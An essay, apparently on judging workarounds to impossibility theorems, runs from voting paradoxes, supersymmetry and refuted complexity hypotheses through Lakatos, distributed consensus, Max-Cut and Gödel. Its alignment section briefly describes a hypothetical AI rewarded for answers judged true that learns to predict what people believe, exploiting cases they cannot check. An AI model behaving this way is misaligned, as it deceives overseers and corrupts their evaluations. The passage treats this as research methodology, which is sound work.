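# Judging the research value of partial solutions to impossibility results

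## What an impossibility theorem rules out and how people get round one

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing can satisfy every requirement on a stated list. Logic, economics, physics and computer science all have famous examples, and research on artificial intelligence has added more. Researchers usually respond to such a theorem by looking for a workaround, a result that achieves part of what the theorem rules out by changing at least one of its assumptions. Some workarounds reveal a lot about the original problem. Others only replace the problem with a new assumption that is just as hard to justify or satisfy.

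Majority voting can give a group circular preferences. Suppose three voters rank three options from best to worst. Voter 1 ranks them ABC, voter 2 ranks them BCA, and voter 3 ranks them CAB. If a majority decides each pair, A beats B with the votes of 1 and 3, B beats C with the votes of 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of 2 and 3. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts.

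No voting rule can work for any rankings the voters may have, always produce a ranking (perhaps with ties), and let a majority decide every pair. Any two of these demands can be met together. Without the demand about majorities, one could award two points for a first place and one for a second. A, B and C would then get three points each, and this tie counts as a ranking, but it overrules a two-to-one majority on every pair. Without the demand for a ranking, one could accept the circle and choose a winner by some other means. Without the demand that the rule work for any rankings, one could keep majority voting for groups whose opinions never form this pattern. The proof gives no reason to prefer one of these options, and choosing among them takes an argument about what the vote is for. Changing the voting method does not by itself remove the problem, since Arrow's 1951 theorem extends it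 from majority voting to every rule that meets a few mild-looking conditions.

### The parts of a no-go theorem

Physicists call their impossibility results no-go theorems, and these have more parts than the voting example. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, distinguishes five:

- the goal, G, which is whatever people hoped to achieve;
- the substantive assumptions, P, which are claims about the world such as the conservation of energy;
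- the mathematical structure, M, which represents those claims and supplies the tools of the derivation;
- the framework, F, in which the derivation takes place: pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a simplified model;
- the background assumptions, B, which are well-supported beliefs that the derivation never uses but that its result may contradict.

A no-go result exists when the consequences of P, M and F contradict G, or when they allow G only by contradicting B. Dardashti abbreviates this as ⟨P, M, F ↯ G, B⟩ ⇒ ¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬M, where the jagged arrow marks the contradiction, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". At least one of the five must be given up. The formula is a guide to possible lines of research and is not strict logic, because changing one part usually forces changes in the others.

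### Coleman and Mandula's theorem, and supersymmetry

Dardashti's main case comes from the particle physics of the 1960s. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. External symmetries act on space and time. They are the shifts, rotations and changes of velocity in special relativity, which together make up the Poincaré group. Internal symmetries don't act on space and time but turn one kind of particle into another, as Heisenberg's isospin of 1932 exchanges protons and neutrons. The two kinds can always be combined without interacting, in what mathematicians call a direct product, but physicists wanted a symmetry that really mixed them.

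Physicists had two reasons to look for a symmetry that mixed internal and external ones. The first was to explain why protons and neutrons have different masses. If the isospin operator I and the momentum operator p commute, meaning that the order in which they are applied doesn't matter, the two masses must be exactly equal. If instead pI − Ip = cI for some constant c, then m(proton)² = m(neutron)² − c², and experiments can determine c. The second reason was to unify families of particles. Gell-Mann and Ne'eman had sorted the newly discovered particles into families whose members differed in charge but had the same spin. Because spin belongs to the external symmetries, a family with mixed spins would need a mixed symmetry. A scheme called SU(6) joined two of the families into one with 56 members, but only by leaving out relativity.

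Attempts to put relativity back in failed, and the failures led to theorems. McGlinn showed in 1964, by algebra alone, that under two simple conditions only the direct product is possible. The following year, O'Raifeartaigh classified the ways the Poincaré symmetries could be contained in a larger algebra of finite size, and found four. Three allowed a mixture, but O'Raifeartaigh rejected them on physical grounds. One, for instance, required translations in more than four dimensions. In Dardashti's terms, the goal was achievable in those three cases, but the background assumptions ruled it out.

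Coleman and Mandula published the strongest version in 1967. They worked with the S-matrix, which describes how likely particles that enter a collision in one state are to leave it in another. They assumed that the full symmetry group contains the Poincaré group, that only finitely many kinds of particle lie below any given mass, that collision amplitudes vary smoothly with energy and momentum transfer, and that particles scatter off one another at almost all energies. They also assumed a fifth condition, on the mathematical form of the symmetry operators, which they called "both technical and ugly". Together, these conditions imply that the full symmetry group is a direct product. Most physicists thought this meant the goal could not be reached.

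Within seven years of Coleman and Mandula's theorem, three groups had found supersymmetry, though none of them was looking for a way round the theorem. Golfand and Likhtman in Moscow (1971) wanted to explain why the weak nuclear force treats left and right differently. Volkov and Akulov in Kharkov (1972) hoped to explain the neutrino as a Goldstone particle, the massless kind that appears when a symmetry breaks. Wess and Zumino (1974) were extending a two-dimensional symmetry from string theory to four dimensions. In *Supersymmetry Then and Now*, Zumino recalled that he and Wess knew nothing of the earlier work, and that the Kharkov group had not heard of the Moscow paper although both groups published in Russian. By Dardashti's account, none of the original papers cited Coleman and Mandula. Wess and Zumino noticed the apparent conflict afterwards and dealt with it in a footnote to their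 next paper.

They had broken an assumption that was not among the five. Coleman and Mandula represented symmetries by Lie algebras, in which two operators A and B combine through the commutator AB − BA. *The discovery of supergravity and its early development* (2025) calls this the theorem's "hidden assumption". A graded Lie algebra also allows a second class of operators, which combine with one another through the anticommutator AB + BA. These operators change a particle's spin by half a unit, so they put particles of different spin into one family, and the anticommutator of two of them can be a shift in space and time. The result is supersymmetry. Every ordinary Lie algebra is also a graded one, so switching to graded algebras lost no generality. Mathematicians had been using graded algebras since the mid-1950s.

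In 1975 Haag, Łopuszański and Sohnius extended the old theorem to cover the new algebras. *Beyond the Standard Model Lectures* (2016) reports their conclusion that the most general symmetry is the supersymmetric version of the Poincaré group, again in a direct product with internal symmetries. This is close to a matching limit, a proof that a workaround achieves as much as any method could under its assumptions. It also shows that the older hope was only partly fulfilled. Particles of different spin can share a family, but a symmetry like Gell-Mann and Ne'eman's remains separate from those of space and time. The mass difference between protons and neutrons, which had motivated some of the early work, turned out not to require mixing the two kinds of symmetry, since the particles consist of different quarks. Experiments have so far found no evidence that nature is supersymmetric.

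Impossibility proofs outside high theory can also rest on unlisted assumptions. The computer scientist Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, describes a paper from the early 1900s which proved, from correct physics and reasonable figures for the energy in chemical fuel, that no rocket could reach orbit. The proof assumed that the rocket's mass was constant, but a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, and dropping empty stages makes it lighter faster. Lipton had lost the reference and was relying on memory, but the physical explanation is sound enough.

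### Kinds of workaround

Workarounds differ in which assumption they change. Most of the examples in this table are Lipton's.

| Change | What is impossible | What works instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken a requirement | A ranking that follows the majority on every pair, whatever the votes | A points count, which still follows the voters on any pair where all of them agree |
| Restrict the inputs | A program that decides, for every program, whether it will ever stop | A check for programs whose loops all have fixed bounds, since these always stop |
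| Add information | Trisecting every angle with compass and unmarked straightedge | A ruler with two marks on it, which carry a known length from place to place |
| Accept approximation or probability | Guaranteed agreement among computers with no shared timing, if even one may crash | Protocols that use random choices or fail with very small probability |
| Change the mathematics | Mixing internal and external symmetries in a Lie algebra | Supersymmetry, in a graded Lie algebra |

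Each change has a drawback that can be hard to see. Restricting the inputs to well-behaved cases can exclude the most interesting ones, as a mathematician who works on tilings argued in a comment on Lipton's essay. No algorithm can decide for every set of shapes whether copies of them will cover the plane, though for most sets the answer is obvious. The theorem implies that strange sets must exist, and the search for them led to shapes that cover the plane without ever repeating the pattern. Restricting the problem to well-behaved shapes would have excluded them.

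Another commenter described how designers of aircraft computers replaced the hard problem of agreement with the hard problem of deciding which failures can happen. If one computer may fail in an arbitrary way, the theory requires at least four of them, exchanging two rounds of messages over three independent channels. According to the commenter, few airliners carried that much redundancy, because designers ruled out certain failures as too unlikely to consider. Without those failures, the theorem no longer applies and cheaper designs suffice, but nobody could measure the risk of ignoring them.

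### Results that rest on an unproved hypothesis

Every theorem in the table is unconditional, meaning that its proof relies on no unproven hypothesis. People can get round such a theorem by changing its assumptions, but they cannot overturn it. Much of what computer scientists believe about hard problems does depend on unproven hypotheses. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained why in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with William Gasarch. The field lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds on running time unconditionally, so researchers show that a problem is hard if some plausible hypothesis is true. Fortnow thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove the main hypotheses in the near future.

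One of them was refuted ten years later. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three literals. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, held that no method is fundamentally better: for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced an algorithm whose exponent is of order n · log log n / √(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c, and the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Simpler proofs followed within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a further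 simplification a month later.

The refutation has no practical effect on running times. Szeider calculates from the paper's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. But the refutation does undermine other results that relied on the hypothesis. Fortnow gives examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One concerns the search for k points in a network of n points that are all directly linked to one another. The hypothesis implied that the obvious method, which takes about n^k steps, was essentially the best possible. That argument no longer holds, though Fortnow points out that its conclusion may still be true.

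Whether a result that relied on a failed assumption is refuted or only loses its support depends on which problems translate into which. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), notes that two other hardness assumptions failed in the same month. One was that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps; Anthropic got the exponent down to 1.9992. Fifteen or twenty other problems translate into that one and back, so they can all now be solved faster too. But the new 3-SAT algorithm didn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much.

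Theorists soon began to rebuild on a weaker hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to one from 1990, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict it. The paper proves that, under this hypothesis, if a 3-SAT formula of size s translates into another problem at size about s^b, then no algorithm solves that problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps, where N is the size of its input. For finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossings, b is 2. ETH ruled out any running time of 2 to a power growing more slowly than √N, and the weaker hypothesis rules out nearly as much, namely 2^(N^(1/2−ε)). However, it cannot be used to distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor, such as k and k log k.

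The repair saves many results and gives up little, but it still rests on a hypothesis, and Brunner and colleagues list fallbacks in case that hypothesis also fails. Gasarch had described the underlying worry two years before the refutations. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in the vast class NP, which is some reason to doubt that one exists. The only support Gasarch could offer for the finer hypotheses was that many people had tried and failed to refute them.

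### Some vocabulary from logic

The impossibility theorems of logic are about proof itself and do not depend on hypotheses of this sort. A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and reasoning by induction. A proof in a theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line.

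A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent theory can be unsound. An example is a theory of the whole numbers in their usual order whose only special axiom is that there is a largest number. This theory is consistent, because the axiom would be true if the numbers stopped at ten, but it is unsound because there is no largest whole number.

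A reflection principle is a statement, made inside a theory, that whatever a given theory proves is true. Arithmetic can express this because one can assign a code number to every formula and every proof, which turns "this statement has a proof" into a claim about numbers. The principle consists of one sentence for each statement φ: if the theory proves φ, then φ. When φ is "0 = 1", which is false, the sentence amounts to the claim that the theory does not prove 0 = 1. For a theory of arithmetic, this is equivalent to saying that the theory is consistent. Accepting the reflection principle for a theory therefore means accepting its consistency, and usually a good deal more.

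## Tests proposed for judging a workaround

There is no agreed test for telling a workaround that researchers can learn from apart from one that only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The main proposals come from the philosophy of physics, the philosophy of mathematics, computer science, and artificial intelligence research, and each addresses a different way a workaround can fail.

### No-go theorems as invitations to explore

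Dardashti advises physicists to treat a no-go theorem, at least at first, as a "go theorem", a guide to the approaches that remain open. Anyone who concludes from such a theorem that the goal is impossible must be certain of all its assumptions, and physicists seldom are. They have good evidence that energy is conserved, for instance, but hardly any for their choice of mathematical structure. Experiments can show that a structure is too narrow to describe a phenomenon, but they cannot rule out the wider structures that contain it.

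Two cases from physics support this advice. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that quantum mechanics could not be completed by "hidden variables", unobserved properties that would settle in advance what each measurement finds. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that the proof assumed what it set out to show, but few people noticed. In 1963 Jauch and Piron still called von Neumann's answer "rather decisive", although David Bohm had published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952. John Bell criticized the proof in 1966. Physicists got around the second impossibility result sooner. Nielsen and Ninomiya proved in 1981 that a simulation on a lattice of points cannot include particles that, like neutrinos, distinguish left from right. About a decade later Kaplan and Shamir found a way to include them by giving the lattice an extra dimension.

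The problem with this advice is that "at first" has no defined end. Dardashti concedes that nobody can work through every possible mathematical structure, so defenders of a programme that has failed for decades can always claim that the right structure is still to be found. If every replacement leads to a new no-go theorem or to absurd physics, the case for the original impossibility grows stronger, but Dardashti does not say when it is strong enough. The advice is also about whether to look for a workaround, and offers little help in judging one that somebody has found.

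In *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, Laudisa (2013) complains that physicists have built "a true industry" of proving what cannot exist in the quantum world, often from assumptions that nobody had good reason to accept. One example is a result Anthony Leggett published in 2003. Many physicists take Bell's theorem to rule out theories that are both local and "realistic", so Leggett considered theories that allow influences at a distance but still give particles definite properties independent of any measurement. Quantum mechanics violates an inequality that these theories must satisfy, and some concluded that realism itself had failed. Laudisa replies that proofs from the 1960s had already shown such properties to be incompatible with quantum mechanics, with or without locality, and that Bohm's theory never needed them.

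Laudisa suspects that the search for negative results hides an "implicit tendency to avoid or postpone the really hard job" (quoted by Dardashti), which includes saying what quantum theory is about. Dardashti answers that people want hidden variables for different reasons. Some want a picture of reality, while others ask whether quantum probabilities obey the ordinary rules of probability, and a theorem that doesn't help the first group may still help the second. Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, sides partly with each, extending Laudisa's criticism to a theorem of Malament's about quantum field theory but defending one of Gisin's against it. The dispute matters for workarounds because escaping a theorem achieves little if its assumptions were unreasonable from the start.

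### Lakatos on good and bad repairs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians repair a claim after finding a problem with it. *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula. A solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces always seems to satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Cauchy's proof removes one face, stretches the rest flat like a sheet of rubber, and draws diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Removing triangles one by one from the outside doesn't change it either, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Adding back the face removed at the start brings the total to 2.

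The pupils then find counterexamples. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. They respond in several ways, three of which Lakatos made famous:

- **Monster-barring** changes the definitions. The hollow cube, someone insists, was never a real polyhedron.
- **Exception-barring** accepts the counterexample and retreats to safe ground, for instance by claiming the formula only for solids without dents or holes.
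- **Lemma-incorporation** finds the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and makes that step a condition of the theorem.

The hollow cube and the frame both break Cauchy's first step, since neither can be flattened after a face is removed. The improved theorem covers every solid that can be, provided that no face has a hole. That includes many solids with dents, which the cautious retreat had needlessly excluded. It also suggests that the exceptions occur because V − E + F depends on how a surface is connected. Mathematicians now use this quantity to classify surfaces.

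People who work around an impossibility theorem have the same options. Limiting majority voting to groups whose majority preferences never form a cycle is exception-barring. Finding that Coleman and Mandula's proof needed an ordinary Lie algebra, and asking what still holds without one, is closer to lemma-incorporation.

Lakatos proposed a more general standard in a 1970 essay on scientific research programmes. A series of changes to a theory is progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the predictions turn out to be right. It is degenerating if each change only protects the theory from facts already known. This standard identifies repairs that are correct but achieve nothing, which checking the proofs would not reveal.

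Lakatos's test works best in hindsight. He allowed that a degenerating programme may recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, nobody can use the standard to decide when to give up. The test is also harder to apply in mathematics, which has no experiments to confirm a prediction. The natural substitute is a new theorem, but almost any change of assumptions produces one. It is better evidence of a workaround's value if people working on other problems find the result useful.

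### Making people state what they will settle for

In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) surveyed impossibility results for computers that cooperate by exchanging messages or sharing memory. She found that all of them rest on the single idea that a computer with the same information in two situations must behave the same way in both, even if the situations call for different behaviour.

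Lynch sees a practical use for impossibility results. A designer who learns that a goal is impossible will usually keep working, because the goal was flexible, and settle for something like success with high enough probability. The proof forces the designer to state that weaker goal. Lynch tells of one team that discovered their system could not provide the guarantee they believed it did, and they carried on with the project and corrected their description of it.

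Proofs of this kind can also show that an assumption that looked like a technicality is essential. Lynch, Mansour and Fekete showed that no protocol can deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets if the protocol has only finitely many packet labels and needs, in the best case, only a bounded number of packets for each message. Attiya, Fischer, Wang and Zuck then designed a protocol that works with finitely many labels but without the bound. Later messages need more and more packets, so the network slows down without end. Lynch calls this kind of workaround a counterexample algorithm. Nobody would use it, but it is informative because it proves that the impossibility result depends on the bound.

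A weaker goal can be clearly stated and still not be worth achieving. Lynch warns that researchers easily state a problem so strongly that it is impossible for trivial reasons, for example by requiring a system to keep granting a resource that users don't have to return. They can also state it so weakly that a trivial algorithm solves it. A designer can't learn from the proof whether the remaining guarantee is useful.

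### Impossibility results as design rules

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, makes the most ambitious claim of this kind, that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule. Guo counts an impossibility result as a design specification if designers can compute the boundary from observable features of the system, crossing it reduces performance by a stated amount, and the result leads to a definite engineering decision. Sorting is a familiar example. Any method that works only by comparing items needs on the order of n log n comparisons to sort n items, so a programmer who wants more speed should look for a method that uses the items' digits instead.

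The thesis's main case is a limit on how many steps a language model can reason through before its accuracy collapses. Guo puts this depth, d*, between 19 and 31 steps for twelve model designs. Up to d* the model may reason alone, between d* and 2d* the designer should add redundant checks, and beyond 2d* an external program should take over. The formula is d* ≈ 2.74 · log L · √(log d), where L is the number of layers and d is their width, which gives about 27 steps for a model with 32 layers of width 4,096. But the theorem gives only an upper bound with an unspecified constant. The formula comes from fitting a curve to results from the twelve designs, all from 2024 or earlier, on three tasks. Most of the practical guidance therefore depends on measurement and could change with newer models.

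Guo also says that an impossibility result in AI would count against the principle if its only practical lesson were to avoid the problem entirely. Guo knows of no such result in the areas the thesis covers. But one is hard to imagine, because a designer can rephrase even "avoid this" as a rule about where to stop. Guo also tried to combine guarantees about adapting a model with guarantees about systems that look up documents, and ran into three obstacles. One was that the two kinds of error probably share a cause, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. Guo classified this failure as another impossibility of the same type, with its own gap, cost and direction for future work. If the method's failures also count as examples of its success, very little could count against the principle.

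Guo proposes a stricter test elsewhere in the thesis, writing that the method is only a classification if combining two results never gives a stronger guarantee than having both separately. Guo proves two combinations, one of which joins results from two of the thesis's four areas. Of the other five pairs of areas, one is the obstructed case and four remain open.

### Plans that miss the hard part

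Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often have to judge a proposal without a theorem to test it against. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed several colleagues' plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). Soares expected an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than the good behavior it learned in training. Soares asked where each plan dealt with this problem, and concluded that most either solved a different problem or assumed without saying so that this one would not arise.

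The question is useful because a plan can be correct at every step and still assume away the whole difficulty. But the answer depends on knowing what the hard part is. A researcher who doubts that abilities and good behaviour will diverge as Soares expected will see nothing missing from the plan. An impossibility theorem helps here because it explicitly lists its requirements and assumptions, so critics and defenders can at least agree on which one the workaround changed.

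Paul Christiano described a more systematic procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). Christiano proposes a method for training an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which that method produces a badly misaligned system. If there is such a story, the method needs changing, and no one has to build a dangerous system to find this out. For example, a system rewarded for answers that people judge to be true might learn to predict what people will believe, which earns the same reward wherever they cannot check.

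Lynch worked in much the same way, alternating between designing an algorithm and trying to prove that none could exist. Sometimes the reason an algorithm failed grew into a proof, or a failed proof showed what an algorithm would need. In one case, Lynch and two colleagues set out to prove that n processes need about n values of shared memory to take turns fairly, and instead found an algorithm that needed only about n/2. Lynch also reports that intuitions about which way a result would go were wrong about half the time. That is a reason for caution about Christiano's procedure, since failing to think of a failure story may show only a lack of imagination, and without a proof nobody knows when the search for stories is complete.

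### Four questions to ask of a workaround

These views suggest four questions:

1. **Is the new assumption easier to meet than the old goal?** If it is just as hard to justify or satisfy, the workaround has produced a relocated difficulty. This is Soares's worry, and Lynch's demand for clear statements makes it possible to check.
2. **Does the impossibility return?** Sometimes a new theorem of the same kind applies to the workaround itself. One response to the theorems about hidden variables, for instance, is to loosen the standard axioms of probability, but Dardashti notes that physicists have since proved no-go theorems for some of the looser versions too. Such a returning impossibility suggests that the changed assumption was not the real source of the trouble.
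3. **Is there a matching limit?** A proof that nothing could do better shows exactly how much the change of assumption was worth.
4. **Did the work yield results beyond its own problem?** This is Lakatos's standard, adapted to fields without experiments.

A workaround can do well on one question and badly on another. The protocol that slows down forever does badly on the first question, but it showed which assumption the original proof needed. Computer science has two good examples of matching limits.

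### Agreement among unreliable computers

Suppose several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on the same value. Messages always arrive eventually, but they may take any length of time, and one computer may stop without warning. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in the 1980s that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision, because the other computers can't tell a stopped computer from a slow one.

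Lynch prefers a later version of the proof, by Bridgeland and Watro, which has three steps. First, any protocol that can survive one failure has a starting position from which either 0 or 1 may still be chosen. Second, any protocol that has such a position and works when nothing fails can reach a point where one sequence of steps by a single computer, p, acting alone, leads to 0 and another leads to 1. Third, suppose the others receive nothing more from p after that point. They must decide without it, in case it has stopped. But p may already have decided the opposite way without the others receiving any sign of it, so the protocol may fail.

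Workarounds appeared quickly. Ben-Or let the computers make random choices, so that they never disagreed and reached a decision with probability one. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer allowed a protocol to run for ever if messages were late, as long as it finished when messages arrived in reasonable time. These methods showed that random choices or timely messages were enough, but left open the minimum needed.

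Chandra and Toueg made that question precise in the early 1990s with the idea of a failure detector, a component on each computer that lists the others it suspects of having stopped. The list can be wrong and can change. With Hadzilacos, they then identified the weakest detector that makes agreement possible when a majority of computers keep working. Every stopped computer must eventually be permanently suspected by at least one working computer, and from some moment on there must be at least one working computer that no working computer suspects. The detector can make any number of mistakes before then, and nobody needs to know when that moment has come.

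This detector is the "weakest" in the exact sense that the computers can construct it from any detector that makes agreement possible. The proof finds this minimum information by returning to the situation that made agreement impossible, in which a single computer determines the outcome. The computers pool their detector readings and simulate many possible runs of the agreement protocol. Somewhere in these simulations a single computer determines the result, and it must still be working, because otherwise the protocol would stall. Eventually all the working computers identify the same one and can treat it as their leader.

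No program can provide such a detector in the original setting, since that would contradict the theorem. The difficulty has therefore moved into the detector, but the new assumption is much easier to meet in practice. If delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one, each computer can start with a short waiting time and lengthen it after every false alarm. If delays never stay below a limit, a well-designed protocol may fail to finish but will never let two computers decide differently. Researchers later looked for the weakest detectors for other tasks, so the idea was also useful beyond the problem that prompted it.

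### The best possible approximation to Max-Cut

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The usual workaround is to accept an approximation. Assigning each point to a group by tossing a coin puts half the links between the groups on average, and for years nobody could guarantee much more. In 1994 Goemans and Williamson found a fast method whose average result is at least about 0.878 of the maximum.

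They begin by giving every point a direction in a space of many dimensions, so that linked points face away from one another as far as possible. The directions are chosen to maximise the sum of (1 − cos θ)/2 over all links, where θ is the angle between the directions at the two ends of a link. A technique called semidefinite programming does this quickly. If only two opposite directions were allowed, the maximum sum would equal the size of the best cut. Allowing more directions cannot lower the maximum, so it is always at least the size of the best cut.

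A random plane through the centre then splits the directions into two groups. It separates the ends of a link with probability θ/π. On average, each link therefore achieves at least this fraction of its contribution to the sum:

min over θ of (2/π) · θ/(1 − cos θ) ≈ 0.878

The worst case occurs at an angle of about 134 degrees. This calculation is no evidence that 0.878 is a natural barrier, and a cleverer method might well have beaten it. In the late 1990s Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard, which left the range between the two numbers open.

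Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture of 2002 offered a way to close it. A unique game is a list of variables, each with k possible values, and a list of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable in a pair fixes the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, one can find it easily by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard as soon as a few constraints may fail. For large enough k, it would be NP-hard even to tell games in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than 1%, and likewise for any percentages closer to 100 and 0. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell then showed that, if the conjecture and a statement about voting rules were true, beating the Goemans-Williamson ratio would be NP-hard. Mossel,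 O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz soon proved the statement about voting rules.

The conjecture itself remained unproved until October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, announced that OpenAI had released a proof among 372 mathematical results, with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as "The Unique Games Conjecture and optimal approximation thresholds". According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof rushed to publish a milestone result. The proof makes 0.878 a matching limit, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a better ratio on every network. Aaronson adds that, for a whole range of problems, the conjecture makes even slight improvements on semidefinite programming NP-hard.

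The method was as good in 1994 as it is now, but proving that it was the best possible took 32 years. The lack of a matching limit is therefore weak evidence against a workaround, especially a recent one. A matching limit also does not guarantee understanding. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

### Can the answers be combined into a ranking?

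The four answers may not combine into a single ranking of workarounds, for a reason Samir Okasha gave in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011). Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by several standards, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that there are many reasonable ways to weigh them. Okasha pointed out that each standard ranks competing theories much as a voter ranks candidates, so Arrow's theorem about voting seems to apply to standards too. If it does, no method of choosing among theories is acceptable, whereas Kuhn thought many were.

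The four questions can produce a cycle like the one in Condorcet's example. Suppose three workarounds rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on the plausibility of their assumptions, Y, Z, X on closeness to a matching limit, and Z, X, Y on usefulness elsewhere. Two of these three rankings put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X.

Michael Morreau replied in two papers, in 2014 and 2015, that standards are unlike voters. Arrow's theorem requires a method to work for every combination of rankings. That requirement is sensible in an election because voters can change their minds. But how simple a theory is depends on the theory itself, so if one theory is simpler than another, simplicity could never rank them the other way round. A method for choosing theories need not handle combinations that could never arise, and Arrow's proof doesn't work without the requirement to handle every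 combination.

Morreau's reply defeats the direct argument, but it doesn't guarantee that a good method exists. Some standards are less rigid than simplicity, since a theory's fit with the evidence changes as new evidence comes in. Economists have also proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single, fixed set of rankings. These versions instead require the method to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the standards rank them in the same pattern. One can reasonably reject this condition because it ignores how large the differences are. For example, a workaround with a far more plausible assumption might be the better choice even if its rival comes slightly closer to a matching limit. Okasha favoured a similar solution, using the size of differences as well as their order.

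Such sizes are hard to find for workarounds, because there is no common scale for the plausibility of an assumption and the usefulness of a theorem in another field. The choice is easy when one workaround does better on all four questions, but when the answers conflict, reporting them separately is more informative than combining them into a single score.

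## Gödel's second theorem and later proofs of consistency

In the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert wanted to settle doubts about the infinite sets and other abstract objects that mathematicians relied on. His programme, as Zach (2026) explains in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, was to write mathematics as a formal theory and then prove the theory consistent by "finitary" reasoning, which deals only with concrete objects such as numerals and strings of symbols. A formal proof is a finite string even when its formulas are about infinite sets, so a finitary proof of consistency seemed possible.

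A finitary proof of consistency would have made infinite methods a safe shortcut. Hilbert's example in 1927 was Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose a theory T proves the theorem using infinite sets, and a finitary argument shows that T is consistent. If the theorem had a counterexample, a calculation in T would verify it, and T would be inconsistent. The theorem must therefore be true, and this reasoning is finitary.

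Hilbert's method replaces each claim that some number has property A with a term that stands for such a number. A proof contains finitely many of these terms, so one can try to put actual numbers in their place, starting with 0 everywhere. If this makes an axiom false, the false axiom reveals a number that has the property, and one substitutes the smallest such number. With a single term, the second attempt always works. With many nested terms, correcting one guess can spoil another, so the method also needs a proof that the corrections come to an end. Hilbert believed that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had given such a proof for arithmetic, and was still saying so in December 1930.

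### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel had announced the first incompleteness theorem three months earlier, after setting out to prove the consistency of analysis, the theory of whole numbers and sets of them. The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Formulas and proofs have code numbers, so there is a formula F(x) of arithmetic which means that the sentence obtained by taking the formula with code x and replacing its variable with the number x has no proof. Let m be the code of F, and let G be the sentence F(m). Then G is true exactly when the sentence obtained by putting m into the formula with code m has no proof. The formula with code m is F, so that sentence is G itself, and G is true exactly when G has no proof.

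If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it does not prove G. A proof of G would have a particular code number, and PA could prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of G, so it would also prove not-G. G therefore has no proof in PA, which makes it true. If PA is sound, it does not prove the false sentence not-G either. The argument works for any consistent theory that contains some basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, though G differs from theory to theory.

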